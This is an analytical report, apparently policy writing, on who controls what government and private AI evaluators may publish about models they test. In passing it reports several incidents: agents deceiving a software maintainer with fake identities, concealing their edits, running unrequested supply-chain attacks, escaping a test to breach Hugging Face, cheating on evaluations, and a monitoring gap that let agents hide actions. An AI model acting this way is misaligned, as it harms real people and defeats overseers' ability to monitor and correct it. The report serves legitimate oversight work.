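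## What government AI testers may publish, and who decides

In the surveillance case, the US government ran the programme and kept it secret. With AI models, both the developer that lends the model and the government that employs the tester can keep a danger from the public. The developer can agree to the publication of its own secrets but cannot declassify a government finding.

### How a test runs

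Testing starts with an agreement that the developer is free to refuse. The agreement is often a memorandum of understanding (MOU), which records what each side intends to do. Courts usually cannot enforce an MOU. The developer then gives the tester access to a model, often before releasing it.

*Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* (October 2024) explains what AISI needs at this stage. AISI asks for the version of the model the public will get and a "helpful only" version, which the developer has not trained to refuse dangerous requests. It also wants to be able to switch off the safeguards around the model and to fine-tune it, which means training it further on chosen examples.

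AISI writes much of its report before it sees the model. Staff settle the methods, the scoring rules and the kind of headline claims they expect to make, then get a draft approved in advance because the release may be close. Quick automated tests take a few days, or one to two weeks with checking and reporting. Worrying results lead to another week or two of manual work, and a large jump in capability can require several weeks of probing by outside experts or trials with human volunteers.

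Few people inside AISI know which model is being tested. Each team has a list of named members, and staff use one code name for the company and another for the exercise. AISI also keeps secrets from the developer. It seeks guarantees that the company will not log the test questions, which the company could use to prepare its models for the next test.

The developer hears the results of government testing before the public does. In July 2025, a CAISI team examined ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer on the user's behalf. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) recounts that the team found two security flaws and at first thought attackers could not exploit them. The team then combined the flaws with a technique for hijacking AI agents, and the resulting attack worked about half the time. An attacker could have controlled the computer systems the agent had access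 to in that session and impersonated the user on websites where they were logged in. The public learned of the attack in September, from a post OpenAI wrote to show how well the collaboration worked.

Developers often include testers' findings in a system card, the document they publish with a new model to describe its risks and the tests they ran. A finding can also reach the public in the tester's own report or in statistics that cover many models, or it may not be published. AISI's account of the process explains how it reports to developers, but not who approves its public reports.

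### The agreements behind CAISI's access

OpenAI and Anthropic first signed agreements with CAISI in 2024, when it was still the US AI Safety Institute. It and the British institute soon published two joint reports on models they had tested before release. AISI's list of publications dates the report on an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 19 November 2024 and the one on OpenAI's o1 to 18 December. The original terms therefore allowed a government tester to report publicly on a named American model, at least when the developer did not object.

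The Trump administration later renegotiated the agreements. NIST said the new versions reflected the commerce secretary's directives and the administration's AI Action Plan. On 5 May 2026 CAISI added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, which cover joint research and tests before and after release. A spokesperson told Axios that the partnerships with OpenAI and Anthropic were continuing under "updated MOUs" (*U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*).

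NIST's announcement does not give the agreements' terms on confidentiality or publication. It lists their purposes as sharing information, encouraging voluntary improvements to products, and helping the government understand AI capabilities and international competition, and does not include informing the public among them.

The rest is inference. The agreements very probably protect trade secrets, since federal law already does and few companies would otherwise hand over an unreleased model with its safeguards removed. They probably also let the developer see a report before publication, because the developer receives the findings anyway. It is much less certain that a developer can block a bare conclusion, such as "this model's safeguards fail". That power would matter most to an overseer who wanted to warn the public, and neither NIST nor the spokesperson said whether developers have it.

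### More than 40 evaluations and a handful of reports

NIST's figure of more than 40 evaluations includes all those CAISI had completed, whether or not it had published them. CAISI could hardly have published results on unreleased models without revealing a company's plans.

At least five published assessments are easy to identify. Two are the joint reports from 2024 on American models. The other three cover Chinese models: several DeepSeek models in September 2025, DeepSeek V4 Pro in May 2026, and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 in July 2026. There may be others, but even several times that number would leave most of the 40 unpublished.

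CAISI did not need permission from the Chinese developer of DeepSeek V4 Pro because the model is open-weight, meaning that the developer has published the trained model for anyone to download and run. A tester who downloads such a model has signed no MOU and received no trade secrets in confidence. Kimi K3 was already on public release when CAISI and AISI tested it, but Moonshot had not yet published the weights, and the way it hosted the model limited the testers to a small set of tests.

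The resulting reports are blunt about the models' weaknesses. CAISI found that DeepSeek's models lagged behind American ones in performance, cost, security and adoption, and warned that their security shortcomings and censorship might endanger consumers and national security. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reported that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from trying to develop attacks. In one of ten attempts, the model completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours.

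The same report contains results for American models, which the institutes tested with safeguards disabled. Kimi K3, a Chinese model, reached step 17 of the attack on average, while "the most cyber-capable U.S. models" reached step 28.5. The two best models completed the whole attack in six and seven of their ten attempts. The report does not name them, so readers cannot tell which American models are much better than Kimi K3 at breaking into a network.

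CAISI may criticize Chinese models because it publishes whatever needs no developer's consent, or because the criticism suits the US government, which wants customers to choose American models. Ted Budd, a Republican senator, praised CAISI for this work in the Office of Senator Budd's *CAISI Letter* (2026), saying that it helped businesses avoid unsafe Chinese platforms. There are too few reports to tell the two explanations apart. A critical CAISI report on an American open-weight model would help, because CAISI would not need permission to publish it and the government would have less to gain from it.

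CAISI's findings about American models rarely appear in developers' own documents either. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* noted that OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for its Mythos and Fable models list several vulnerabilities found by AISI and none found by CAISI. CAISI may have found nothing new, since it has about $15 million in funding this year, while AISI has almost six times as much and more than three times the staff. But readers can't tell whether CAISI found nothing, the government classified its findings, or the developers left them out.

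### Executive Order 14409 and the undisclosed framework

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an order that gave the government its own reasons to withhold results. The order, Federal Register's *Executive Order 14409* (2026), gave the Treasury, the NSA and the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, 60 days to set up "a classified benchmarking process" for AI models' cyber capabilities. A benchmark is a standard set of test tasks. The agencies also had to choose a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model", and the NSA's director decides which models qualify. The agencies must consult NIST on the design, but the order does not mention CAISI.

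The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework for access. A developer can ask whether a model it is building is covered and, if it is, give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners. An earlier draft reportedly allowed 90 days (Gizmodo, *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*). The order makes access subject to "nondisclosure requirements" and protections for confidentiality and intellectual property. It also rules out compulsory licensing or preclearance of new models.

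The order does not require anyone to publish results. It directs the agencies to share assessments "with AI developers and researchers as appropriate", but does not include the public. Under CAISI's earlier arrangements, a developer could agree to have a finding published. If officials classify the result of a test as well as the benchmark, the developer's agreement is no longer enough, and company staff with clearances who learn the result may not repeat it. The developer can still publish tests it ran itself.

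The White House finished the framework by its deadline at the start of August but did not release it. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the framework itself is unclassified, but the benchmarks and thresholds are classified. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had seen a draft. They sent joint comments and persuaded the White House to let developers keep comparing versions of their models during development without government interference, according to Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models*. So the companies under review could read and influence rules that the public could not see. The administration has since refused to give key documents to a nonprofit that sued for them, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

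The framework reportedly covers only proprietary models. If so, the classified process applies to the American models that CAISI already needed the developer's agreement to examine, but not to open-weight models, the kind it has written about most freely.

CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported in September that neither the government nor the companies have to release a review's results, or even say whether a company took part. The public knows that OpenAI submitted its GPT-6 Astra model because its chief executive, Sam Altman, chose to say so. He called the process "productive", a description that leaves out what the reviewers found.

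Some of this secrecy is justified, since published hacking tasks could help attackers. A Semafor columnist also argued that critics exaggerate how much there is to hide, since nobody can yet certify a model as safe. He thinks the framework mainly gives the government a head start in understanding new cyber capabilities, which it would want to keep private anyway. But if the government values a capability because others don't know about it, warning the people at risk from it would defeat the purpose of the test, which gives an overseer more reason to worry.

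Secrecy also makes mistakes harder to catch. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu objects that the NSA's director both helps set the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside check. She proposes having the evaluation standards assessed by independent federally funded research centres, whose staff already do classified work. Officials would then get a second opinion, but people outside the classified system would still have to trust the result.

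### The reported order to stop publishing

A week after Trump signed the order, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that the administration had told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments of models while agencies carried out the order. The article, which the Hindustan Times also published as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, cited unnamed people familiar with the matter, who said the instruction came from officials including Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. CAISI could keep testing models and sharing results within government. Officials had also told it to remove its May announcement of agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI.

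The report comes from an established newspaper, but the government has not confirmed it. A White House spokeswoman told the *Journal* that the whole administration was working closely together. She did not deny the halt. Gizmodo repeated the story and got no immediate reply from the White House or CAISI. In his letter of 26 June, Senator Budd referred to "reports" of the halt and asked officials to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible". Transformer later stated the halt as fact. These later accounts show that informed people believed the report, but none includes the instruction itself or a named witness.

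If there was a halt, it was partial or temporary. The Kimi K3 assessment appeared on NIST's website on 23 July, about six weeks later. Officials may have lifted the halt or made an exception for a Chinese model. They also had little to gain by withholding the assessment, because AISI had helped write it and published it too. In October the data company Scale AI released a chemistry benchmark through a partnership with the center, by then renamed CAISSI, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). A benchmark can help others test models, but it is not a finding about any particular model.

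The developers do not seem to have asked for the halt. The *Journal* reported that OpenAI and other companies had talked to officials about CAISI's importance and preserving its power. They may have preferred a familiar technical agency to the NSA for business reasons. Even so, the overseer's own government, not the company being examined, reportedly stopped the reports.

### What AISI has published

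AISI says that it shares "many" of its tools and findings "so everyone can benefit". This general aim does not commit it to reporting on any particular test. But AISI's publication record is much longer than CAISI's, and it includes findings that developers must have disliked.

Some findings appear as trends across many models. AISI's first *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, drew on two years of tests. The Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* summarises the main results, including that testers could bypass the safeguards of every system they tried. The time they needed to find a "universal jailbreak", a general method of getting round a model's safety rules, had risen from minutes to several hours between generations of models. By publishing trends, AISI can warn the public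 about the whole industry without embarrassing one company, but the trends are of little use to a hospital choosing between two products.

AISI names the model in other reports. In 2026 it published separate cyber evaluations of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. That July it reported finding models cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

In August, AISI published its most uncomfortable report, about an incident for which it was partly to blame. On 28 July, its security team noticed data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), staff had been running seven models through a simulated hacking exercise, 122 times in total, with open internet access and the developers' cyber filters switched off. In 10 of those runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real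 people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs.

In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. It researched the project's maintainers, created several fake identities and used them to press a maintainer to accept the code. When someone publicly challenged the submission, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. AISI staff stopped every run within an hour of the alert.

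AISI admitted that it had no monitoring designed to watch the test in real time, and that it had been too slow to reconsider open internet access as models improved. In some runs, a badly configured prompt led the agent to believe that it could solve the task only by going outside the intended scope. AISI could not say how far the agent understood that its targets were real.

The follow-up, on 28 September, covered GPT-6 Astra, which AISI had tested before its release, this time in a simulation and again without its cyber filters. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), Astra carried out a supply-chain attack that nobody had asked for in 29.2% of its runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did the same in 6.3% of its runs, and GPT-5.5 never did. A supply-chain attack plants malicious code in software that other people will install. When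 AISI rewrote the instructions to limit the scope to listed local systems, Astra still occasionally attacked other systems. It often sent requests for permission, received an automated reply to use its best judgement, and sometimes treated that as approval.

AISI said the main weakness of its result was that the model may have noticed it was in a simulation and behaved differently. AISI still thought Astra might attempt the same thing outside a simulation. OpenAI's standard safeguards are designed to block this behaviour, so the 29.2% figure does not apply to the product customers use.

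In December AISI published a test result that a developer might find both flattering and alarming. It had spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network with no deliberately planted route for an attacker, and had predicted that no model released in 2026 would defeat it. GPT-6.2 Astra defeated it in all 12 attempts, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) gives the median cost as $168 and lists AISI's caveats: it had disabled the model's safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a wrongly configured router had given the model a better starting position than intended. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre used this government test to issue a direct public warning, urging organisations to revisit their risk assessments.

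### Whether developers' consent silences testers

These reports show that a tester that depends on developers can publish some unfavorable findings. AISI has reported that one company's model tried to deceive real people and that another's attacked out-of-scope targets in more than a quarter of runs, and it named the models and gave the numbers.

But they do not show that AISI can publish when a developer objects. AISI said it was working closely with Anthropic and OpenAI on the incident, and neither company is known to have opposed the report. AISI would also have struggled to keep the incident quiet, because the agent had written to strangers, met a suspicious maintainer who was free to talk, and left public messages on GitHub, which hosts the software project. OpenAI and Anthropic had also disclosed similar incidents of their own in July, so another disclosure did them less damage than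 the first would have.

OpenAI also had little to lose from AISI's post about Astra. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) is dated 3 September, and Gooding's coverage of the launch, *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, already described the behaviour. AISI's report came 25 days after the system card. It added detail and an independent account, but by then it was too late to argue that OpenAI should delay the release.

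The timing suggests that the developer has influence short of a veto. A developer that can't prevent a critical report may still benefit if the report appears after the launch, alongside the developer's explanation and a note that the tester had switched off the safeguards. Those conditions may also make the developer more willing to agree. A delay of a few weeks can matter as much as a warning's wording, because customers and officials have the most influence over a release before it happens.

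The published record also leaves out the most important cases, because if a developer had refused permission and AISI had complied, there would be no report. A published MOU could settle who decides, as could an open dispute in which AISI published against a company's wishes.

Britain's AISI and the US's CAISI both test models from OpenAI and Anthropic before release, and both depend on the companies' cooperation. AISI regularly publishes results about those companies by name, while CAISI's recent public reports concentrate on Chinese models. AISI's greater resources explain part of the difference, and the two institutes may have signed different terms. Still, if the companies accept public criticism from AISI, their consent is unlikely to be the main reason for CAISI's silence about them. Since June 2026 the bigger obstacle has probably been the US government.

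CAISI's staff are poorly placed to resist it. In April 2026 the White House removed CAISI's newly chosen head, Collin Burns, after four days, partly because he had worked for Anthropic, a company the administration disliked, according to Transformer. Congress has not written CAISI's responsibilities into law, and no official or company has a legal duty to act on its findings. By contrast, Wyden held a Senate seat that the president could not take away, and he could repeat his warning every year.

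| | Senator on the Intelligence Committee | Government AI tester |
|---|---|---|
| Source of access | Senate Resolution 400 and the committee's rules, backed by the power to issue subpoenas | A voluntary agreement with the developer, plus a clearance for classified tests; no agreement needed for open-weight models |
| Who can withdraw it | The Senate, by removing the senator from the committee; the executive can limit notice of the most sensitive covert operations to eight leaders | The developer, by not submitting its next model; the government, by giving the work to another agency |
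| Legal protection | Constitutional immunity from prosecution for a speech in the chamber | No comparable immunity; the Trade Secrets Act applies in the United States and the Official Secrets Act in Britain |
| Security of tenure | A six-year term, which only the voters or a two-thirds vote of the Senate can end against the senator's will | Depends on the government of the day; the White House removed CAISI's head after four days |
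| Public platform | The Senate floor, open hearings and the press, within the secrecy rules | The institute's own reports, if the government allows them and, probably, the developer does not object |

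## Agreeing the right to report before accepting access

The publication terms in CAISI's and AISI's agreements with developers are not public. Private evaluators test the same companies' models and often describe their own publication terms in their reports. Those descriptions are the best evidence of what an overseer can get by asking and what developers refuse.

### Why the terms come first

An evaluator has the most bargaining power before it signs the access agreement, because the developer wants a credible outside opinion and the evaluator can still refuse without breaking a promise. Once the evaluator has signed and examined the model, it may not disclose what it learned unless the developer agrees.

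Before the test, neither side knows what the evaluator will find, so a developer that expects good results loses little by promising to let the evaluator publish. Once the developer has seen a bad result, it knows what embarrassing findings would be published and has more reason to refuse.

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) recommends settling the terms before an assessment begins, as cybersecurity testers and their clients do. Most of its authors work at GovAI, which researches how to govern AI. The paper also recommends that the agreement cover access as well as publication, because clear access rights make it harder for a developer to shut down an inquiry that has found something worrying.

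Evaluators have some leverage because few organisations are qualified to do this work, but a developer can still pick the one that asks for least. A published rule helps an evaluator insist on its terms. Apollo Research, for example, states in its norms that it does not accept work that would misrepresent its research or results, so its negotiators can point to a commitment that the developer could read in advance.

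### What METR could publish, 2025 to 2026

Developers have usually given outside testers more freedom in how they test than in what they publish. OpenAI describes its independent testing as open-ended, with outside teams applying their own methods. It told the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that surveys AI companies about safety, that METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs had tested early versions of its o3 model. It said it reported findings from such tests in its system cards "where possible and relevant", which left OpenAI to judge what was relevant.

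METR has published reports under a range of terms. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's August 2025 report on GPT-5 before publication, which gave OpenAI a veto, though it approved the report. Two months later METR published a review of OpenAI's work on its open-weight models, gpt-oss. OpenAI asked METR to remove one reference, a much smaller intervention than requiring approval of the whole text.

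METR gained more with its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May 2026, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to the report, each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw reasoning, and a wide range of non-public information. METR wrote a private report for each company, the companies approved which non-public information it could disclose, and METR then wrote the public report. Charnock and colleagues add that METR did not need the companies' approval to publish it. The drawback for readers was that METR removed some supporting context without marking each omission.

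That July, OpenAI's agents escaped from an internal test and broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI let METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, investigate how the agents had behaved. The investigators could not query the model involved or look directly at the infrastructure data, and they had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. A visit planned for two days became three visits totaling six days. Reuters reported that the investigators received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after they had pointed out gaps.

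Under the publication terms, OpenAI could redact any non-public information except an agreed description of the engagement's scope and conditions. It redacted some, and the authors discussed in the report how much the redactions mattered. They also changed the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone after OpenAI's feedback, but said that, apart from the redactions, nothing important to their conclusions had been removed. They stood by their findings and praised the access that OpenAI eventually gave them.

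The authors also admitted that they had worried about deterring developers from inviting outside evaluators after serious incidents, and that this worry had shaped their judgement calls in drafting, editing and redacting the report. Editorial control alone cannot remove this pressure, because an evaluator with the final say over every sentence may still soften one in the hope of another invitation.

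METR and Redwood accepted tighter terms for a second project at OpenAI that summer, a trial review of the system that monitors the company's internal agents. Each sent one researcher, who worked under escort on OpenAI's devices between 21 July and 11 August. They found several new vulnerabilities, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI received a 61-page report, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, and the public received a broad summary on 22 October. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from that summary, and the evaluators could not independently disclose any redactions.

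The same two evaluators thus had different rights in two OpenAI projects within a few weeks. One possible reason is that the Hugging Face attack was already public, so OpenAI needed a report that outsiders would believe, whereas nobody outside the company was expecting a review of its monitoring system.

### The promises of September and the talks of October

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company to hosting embedded evaluators, who work inside a developer with access close to an employee's. He promised them desks, company laptops and permissions like those of Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams. He also said they should have the right to publish key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI's Sam Altman also promised "employee-like access", and within days his company said assessors should have "editorial independence".

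The same month, evaluators set out their own minimum conditions in a public letter: independent control of findings, broad access and protection from retaliation. More than 200 researchers signed it, including Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI. Shared conditions make it harder for a developer to turn down a demanding evaluator and hire a more compliant one.

The private talks went less smoothly. Reuters, citing two people familiar with them, reported in October that both companies had sought strict editorial control over evaluators' publications as recently as the 5th. The companies feared that evaluators might carry trade secrets to rivals. Ideas under discussion included having employees watch the embedded teams at work and barring evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. That restriction would protect secrets but make an evaluator more dependent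 on a single client.

By 8 October, talks between Anthropic and some evaluators seemed to have changed. This account comes from anonymous sources, but the companies' replies confirm part of it. Anthropic said it did not accurately describe all its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before controlled their methods, criteria, conclusions and what to publish. But it reserved the right to comment on and approve new firms' reports while those firms learned how its models work and built a relationship with it. Approving reports is editorial control, so Amodei's promise apparently did not yet cover new evaluators.

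OpenAI replied that it did not seek approval over the full text of reports. It said it normally redacts confidential information and that evaluators may disclose whether it made major redactions. Reuters also saw a contract of the kind already in use, which can bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent. Such a clause may be harmless or amount to a veto, depending on what counts as confidential under the contract.

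Evaluators could cite the September promises, but these were of limited use. Mikita Balesni, one of three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed that autumn, said he had watched outside auditors bargain for small improvements in access. He asked colleagues why the talks were happening at all, given Altman's public commitment, and nobody had a good answer.

### What OpenAI agreed in November

On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. In a statement quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI promised "deep access" to internal models and systems, and said the agreements supported its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. This voluntary accord, which leading AI companies had signed in September, called for independent evaluation but did not specify how to do it.

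Apollo obtained the most detailed publication terms. Its team of six will work inside OpenAI for four months and look for signs that models covertly work against their developers. In its announcement, quoted by the blogger thezvi in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo commits to two public reports on its methods, conclusions and limitations, including questions it could not assess. OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information, even if it is the evidence behind a conclusion, but "not simply because a finding is unfavorable". Apollo may explain how the redactions affect its conclusions.

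METR will check OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run for misaligned behaviour, meaning behaviour that conflicts with the developer's intentions. Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding the actions its developers want. METR sets its own priorities within that run, but OpenAI conceded in a footnote that the scope was "less expansive" than METR had proposed. The two have agreed in principle on another study of OpenAI's monitoring, but were still discussing its scope.

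Transluce has six weeks to judge whether OpenAI's alignment tests are good enough, and a longer study is planned for early 2027. According to thezvi, it may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. If Transluce finds a dangerous flaw in such a model, the public may never hear of it, even though the agents that attacked Hugging Face came from internal testing. Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, is closer to a technical partner than to an overseer. It will publish some findings, but OpenAI named its own researchers as the main audience for the work.

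Critics focused on the assessors' limited access. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, complained in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and none could read the company's internal messages. If an employee outside OpenAI's approved list approaches Apollo's team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI answered that embedded assessments have no agreed standards yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects the relationships to deepen.

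Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objected that OpenAI could set different terms for each assessor. The magazine's publisher has sued OpenAI, but the published terms support the objection. They also suggest that OpenAI conceded more on the wording of reports than on what the assessors could see.

### What counts as confidential

How useful the rest of an agreement is depends on how it defines confidential information. The widest definition covers everything non-public, as in the Hugging Face investigation. That includes unpublished test results, so an overseer would need the developer's permission even to say that the safeguards failed.

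A closed list of permitted redactions is safer for the evaluator. Amodei proposed four kinds of material that a developer could redact: security-sensitive, legally privileged, commercially sensitive, and confidential to a third party. The third is the weak one, because a developer could call a failed safety test commercially sensitive on the grounds that news of it could reduce sales. His proposal deals with this by forbidding redactions made only because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo's agreement has the same limit.

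The limit is hard to enforce because a company that dislikes a finding can usually point to a related trade secret. A person with experience of past dealings told Reuters that the information an evaluator needs to judge risk can overlap with what companies consider crucial property, which leads to arguments and redactions. An evaluator can strengthen the limit by requiring the developer to mark each disputed passage and give a written reason.

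The contract also has to cover what employees say. Apollo may not publish information from conversations with OpenAI staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. This keeps an engineer's mistaken remark from being published as fact. It also lets OpenAI hold back a true remark by declining to confirm it, but Apollo may then say that OpenAI declined and explain how that limits its conclusions.

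### Comment, veto and deadlines

A comment clause lets the developer read the draft, point out errors and ask for cuts, but the evaluator decides what to change. A veto clause bars the evaluator from publishing without the developer's consent. A redaction clause lets the developer remove specified information but not stop the report.

Developers have a fair case for seeing a draft, because evaluators make mistakes and a report can accidentally reveal a working attack. A clause that lets the developer comment on the draft addresses the mistakes, and a narrow redaction clause addresses the accidental disclosure. A veto adds only the power to block conclusions that are accurate and safe to publish.

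An exit clause can amount to a veto. Charnock and colleagues discuss one that would let a developer withdraw before publication, leaving the public with only the engagement's purpose and dates. The clause might persuade nervous companies to take part, but Charnock and colleagues warn that saying only that a review occurred can create a false sense of security. They conclude that evaluators need guarantees that developers cannot block their findings.

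A comment clause without a deadline can work as a veto too, because the developer's lawyers can hold up publication indefinitely by continuing to review the draft. Charnock and colleagues propose a "time-limited opportunity" to correct facts and request redactions. The contract should also say that the evaluator may publish any passage the developer has not specifically objected to by the deadline. The review period should start when the developer receives the draft, and a revised draft should not restart it, or each round of corrections would add more delay.

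### Conclusions without evidence, and notices of removal

A developer sometimes has good reason to withhold evidence, but the evaluator still needs the right to publish its conclusion. Apollo has this right, but OpenAI may limit which supporting evidence appears. Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos para detectar si sus modelos de IA intentan* (2026) notes that outsiders may then struggle to check how Apollo reached its conclusions. Readers would have to rely on Apollo's reputation, but a conclusion they can't fully check is still far more useful than none to someone deciding whether to use a model next week.

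Evaluators should also secure the right to say that something is missing. The Hugging Face report could discuss what its redactions meant, while the monitoring review could not reveal redactions without permission. OpenAI told Reuters in October that evaluators may disclose major redactions, and METR and Redwood said they expected greater transparency in future work. Charnock and colleagues recommend a stronger right, which lets evaluators state whether the missing material affects their conclusions. Without that statement, a reader who learns that 12 passages were removed cannot tell whether the cuts were trivial or took out most of the report's substance.

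### An arbiter, and someone to tell in an emergency

The contract could name an outside arbiter, such as a retired judge with a technical adviser, to decide whether a passage contains a real secret when the developer and the evaluator disagree. The arbiter would read the passage under the same duty of secrecy and rule within a few days. This would keep the developer from judging its own claim, without giving the evaluator a final say that might lead the developer to refuse access. A neutral third party could hold the evaluator's notes so that the arbiter could examine the original evidence.

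Arbitration costs money, and a slow arbiter would help whichever side wanted delay. For some disputes, Charnock and colleagues suggest publishing the unresolved disagreement beside the findings, which is cheaper. This works when the two sides disagree about what a result means, but it cannot settle whether the result may be published at all.

Some dangers are too urgent to wait for publication, and publicizing others would help attackers. For these cases, the contract should name the people the evaluator may tell immediately and exempt such reports from the duty of confidence. Charnock and colleagues propose that the evaluator first tell a senior employee responsible for safety. It could then take serious or unresolved concerns to the board or a similar body. In exceptional cases, such as an imminent threat to safety, it would send a largely unredacted report to a government body. The agreement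 would set the threshold and name the recipient in advance.

Informal arrangements can work while the developer cooperates. In March 2026 a METR researcher spent three weeks testing Anthropic's monitoring of its internal agents, apparently with no formal escalation procedure. One bug had left some agents' calls unmonitored, and Anthropic fixed it less than 24 hours after METR identified it. A formal procedure matters when the developer disagrees or would lose a lot by acting. Charnock and colleagues accept that companies may resist reports to government while assessments remain voluntary.

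### Keeping access after a bad report

A contract can protect an evaluator during an engagement by running for a fixed term, listing the breaches that would justify ending it early, and stating that an unfavourable finding is not one of them. It can also include a safe harbour, a promise that the developer will not sue over good-faith work within the agreed scope. Charnock and colleagues would also rule out payments that depend on the result.

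No contract of this kind obliges a developer to invite the evaluator back. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost", whether or not anyone says so. The admission in the Hugging Face report supports her claim. Longer engagements help somewhat, because an evaluator with two years of guaranteed access has less to fear than one hoping for another two weeks.

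Other industries solve the problem by law. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations at least two resident inspectors at each nuclear plant, and the plant's owner cannot refuse to renew their assignments. An Illinois law, SB 315, partly solves the problem for AI by requiring large developers to hire an independent auditor every year, but a developer can still replace a strict auditor with a more lenient one. Evaluators could reduce that risk by collectively refusing to replace a colleague whom a developer dropped for publishing.

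### GovAI's proposal beside Apollo's agreement

Charnock and colleagues at GovAI describe what they think evaluators should have, while Apollo's terms are ones that an evaluator and a developer actually agreed to. The two are similar on publication but differ widely on access.

| Subject | GovAI's proposal | Apollo's agreement with OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Access to systems and data | Equal to that of staff doing similar work; the developer must give a specific reason for any refusal | Agreed models, periods and questions; OpenAI may withhold material for technical, security or intellectual property reasons |
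| Access to employees | Interviews, meetings and internal messaging channels | Employees approved by OpenAI; Apollo can ask to speak to others |
| Duration | Continuous | Four months |
| Public reports | Detailed reports at least every quarter | Two reports |
| Redactions | Narrow; none made simply because a finding is unfavourable | OpenAI may request them for confidential information, including evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable |
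| Notice of redactions | Evaluator says whether they affect its conclusions | Apollo can explain how they affect its conclusions |

Apollo's publication terms are good by the standard of 2025, when OpenAI staff had to approve METR's GPT-5 report. But a right to publish covers only what the evaluator has seen. Apollo has to agree the models, periods and questions with OpenAI, which also selects the employees Apollo may speak to. Its report may therefore miss problems outside those limits, though Apollo can at least list the questions it could not assess.

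Apollo may have been right to accept. GovAI's proposal would take much more of a developer's staff time and put its secrets at much greater risk, and no developer had to offer anything. But the pilot could become the standard, so an evaluator that accepts narrow access would do well to write a renegotiation date into the contract.

### A serious finding two weeks before release

The analyst in the opening example worked for a private evaluator and found that a simple rewording made an unreleased model produce working attacks on a patient-records system. Suppose she confirms the result 14 days before the planned release and sends the developer a draft two days later.

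Under a veto clause, the developer has no deadline. It may take the finding seriously and postpone the launch. But it can ask for further tests, pass the draft to its lawyers and release the model on schedule without breaking the contract. The analyst can keep pressing the developer and use any emergency channel in the agreement, but she cannot publish, even after the release. Hospitals learn about the weakness when the developer chooses to tell them or when someone exploits it.

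A 10-day comment clause gives the developer until two days before the release to respond. Suppose it asks her to remove the exact rewording, correct the name of the model version, and delete the sentence saying that the safeguards fail. She accepts the first change because the wording would help attackers, and the second because the developer is right. She refuses the third because the sentence reveals no method and the developer objects only that it would hurt sales. She publishes her conclusion with a note that she has withheld the method and that leaving it out does not affect the result.

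Hospitals then have two days' warning, which is enough to postpone using the model but not to do much else. The clause probably does more good earlier, by putting pressure on the developer. Because the developer has no veto, it knows from the day the draft arrives that the conclusion will become public before the launch, and it has ten days to fix the fault or announce a delay on its own terms.

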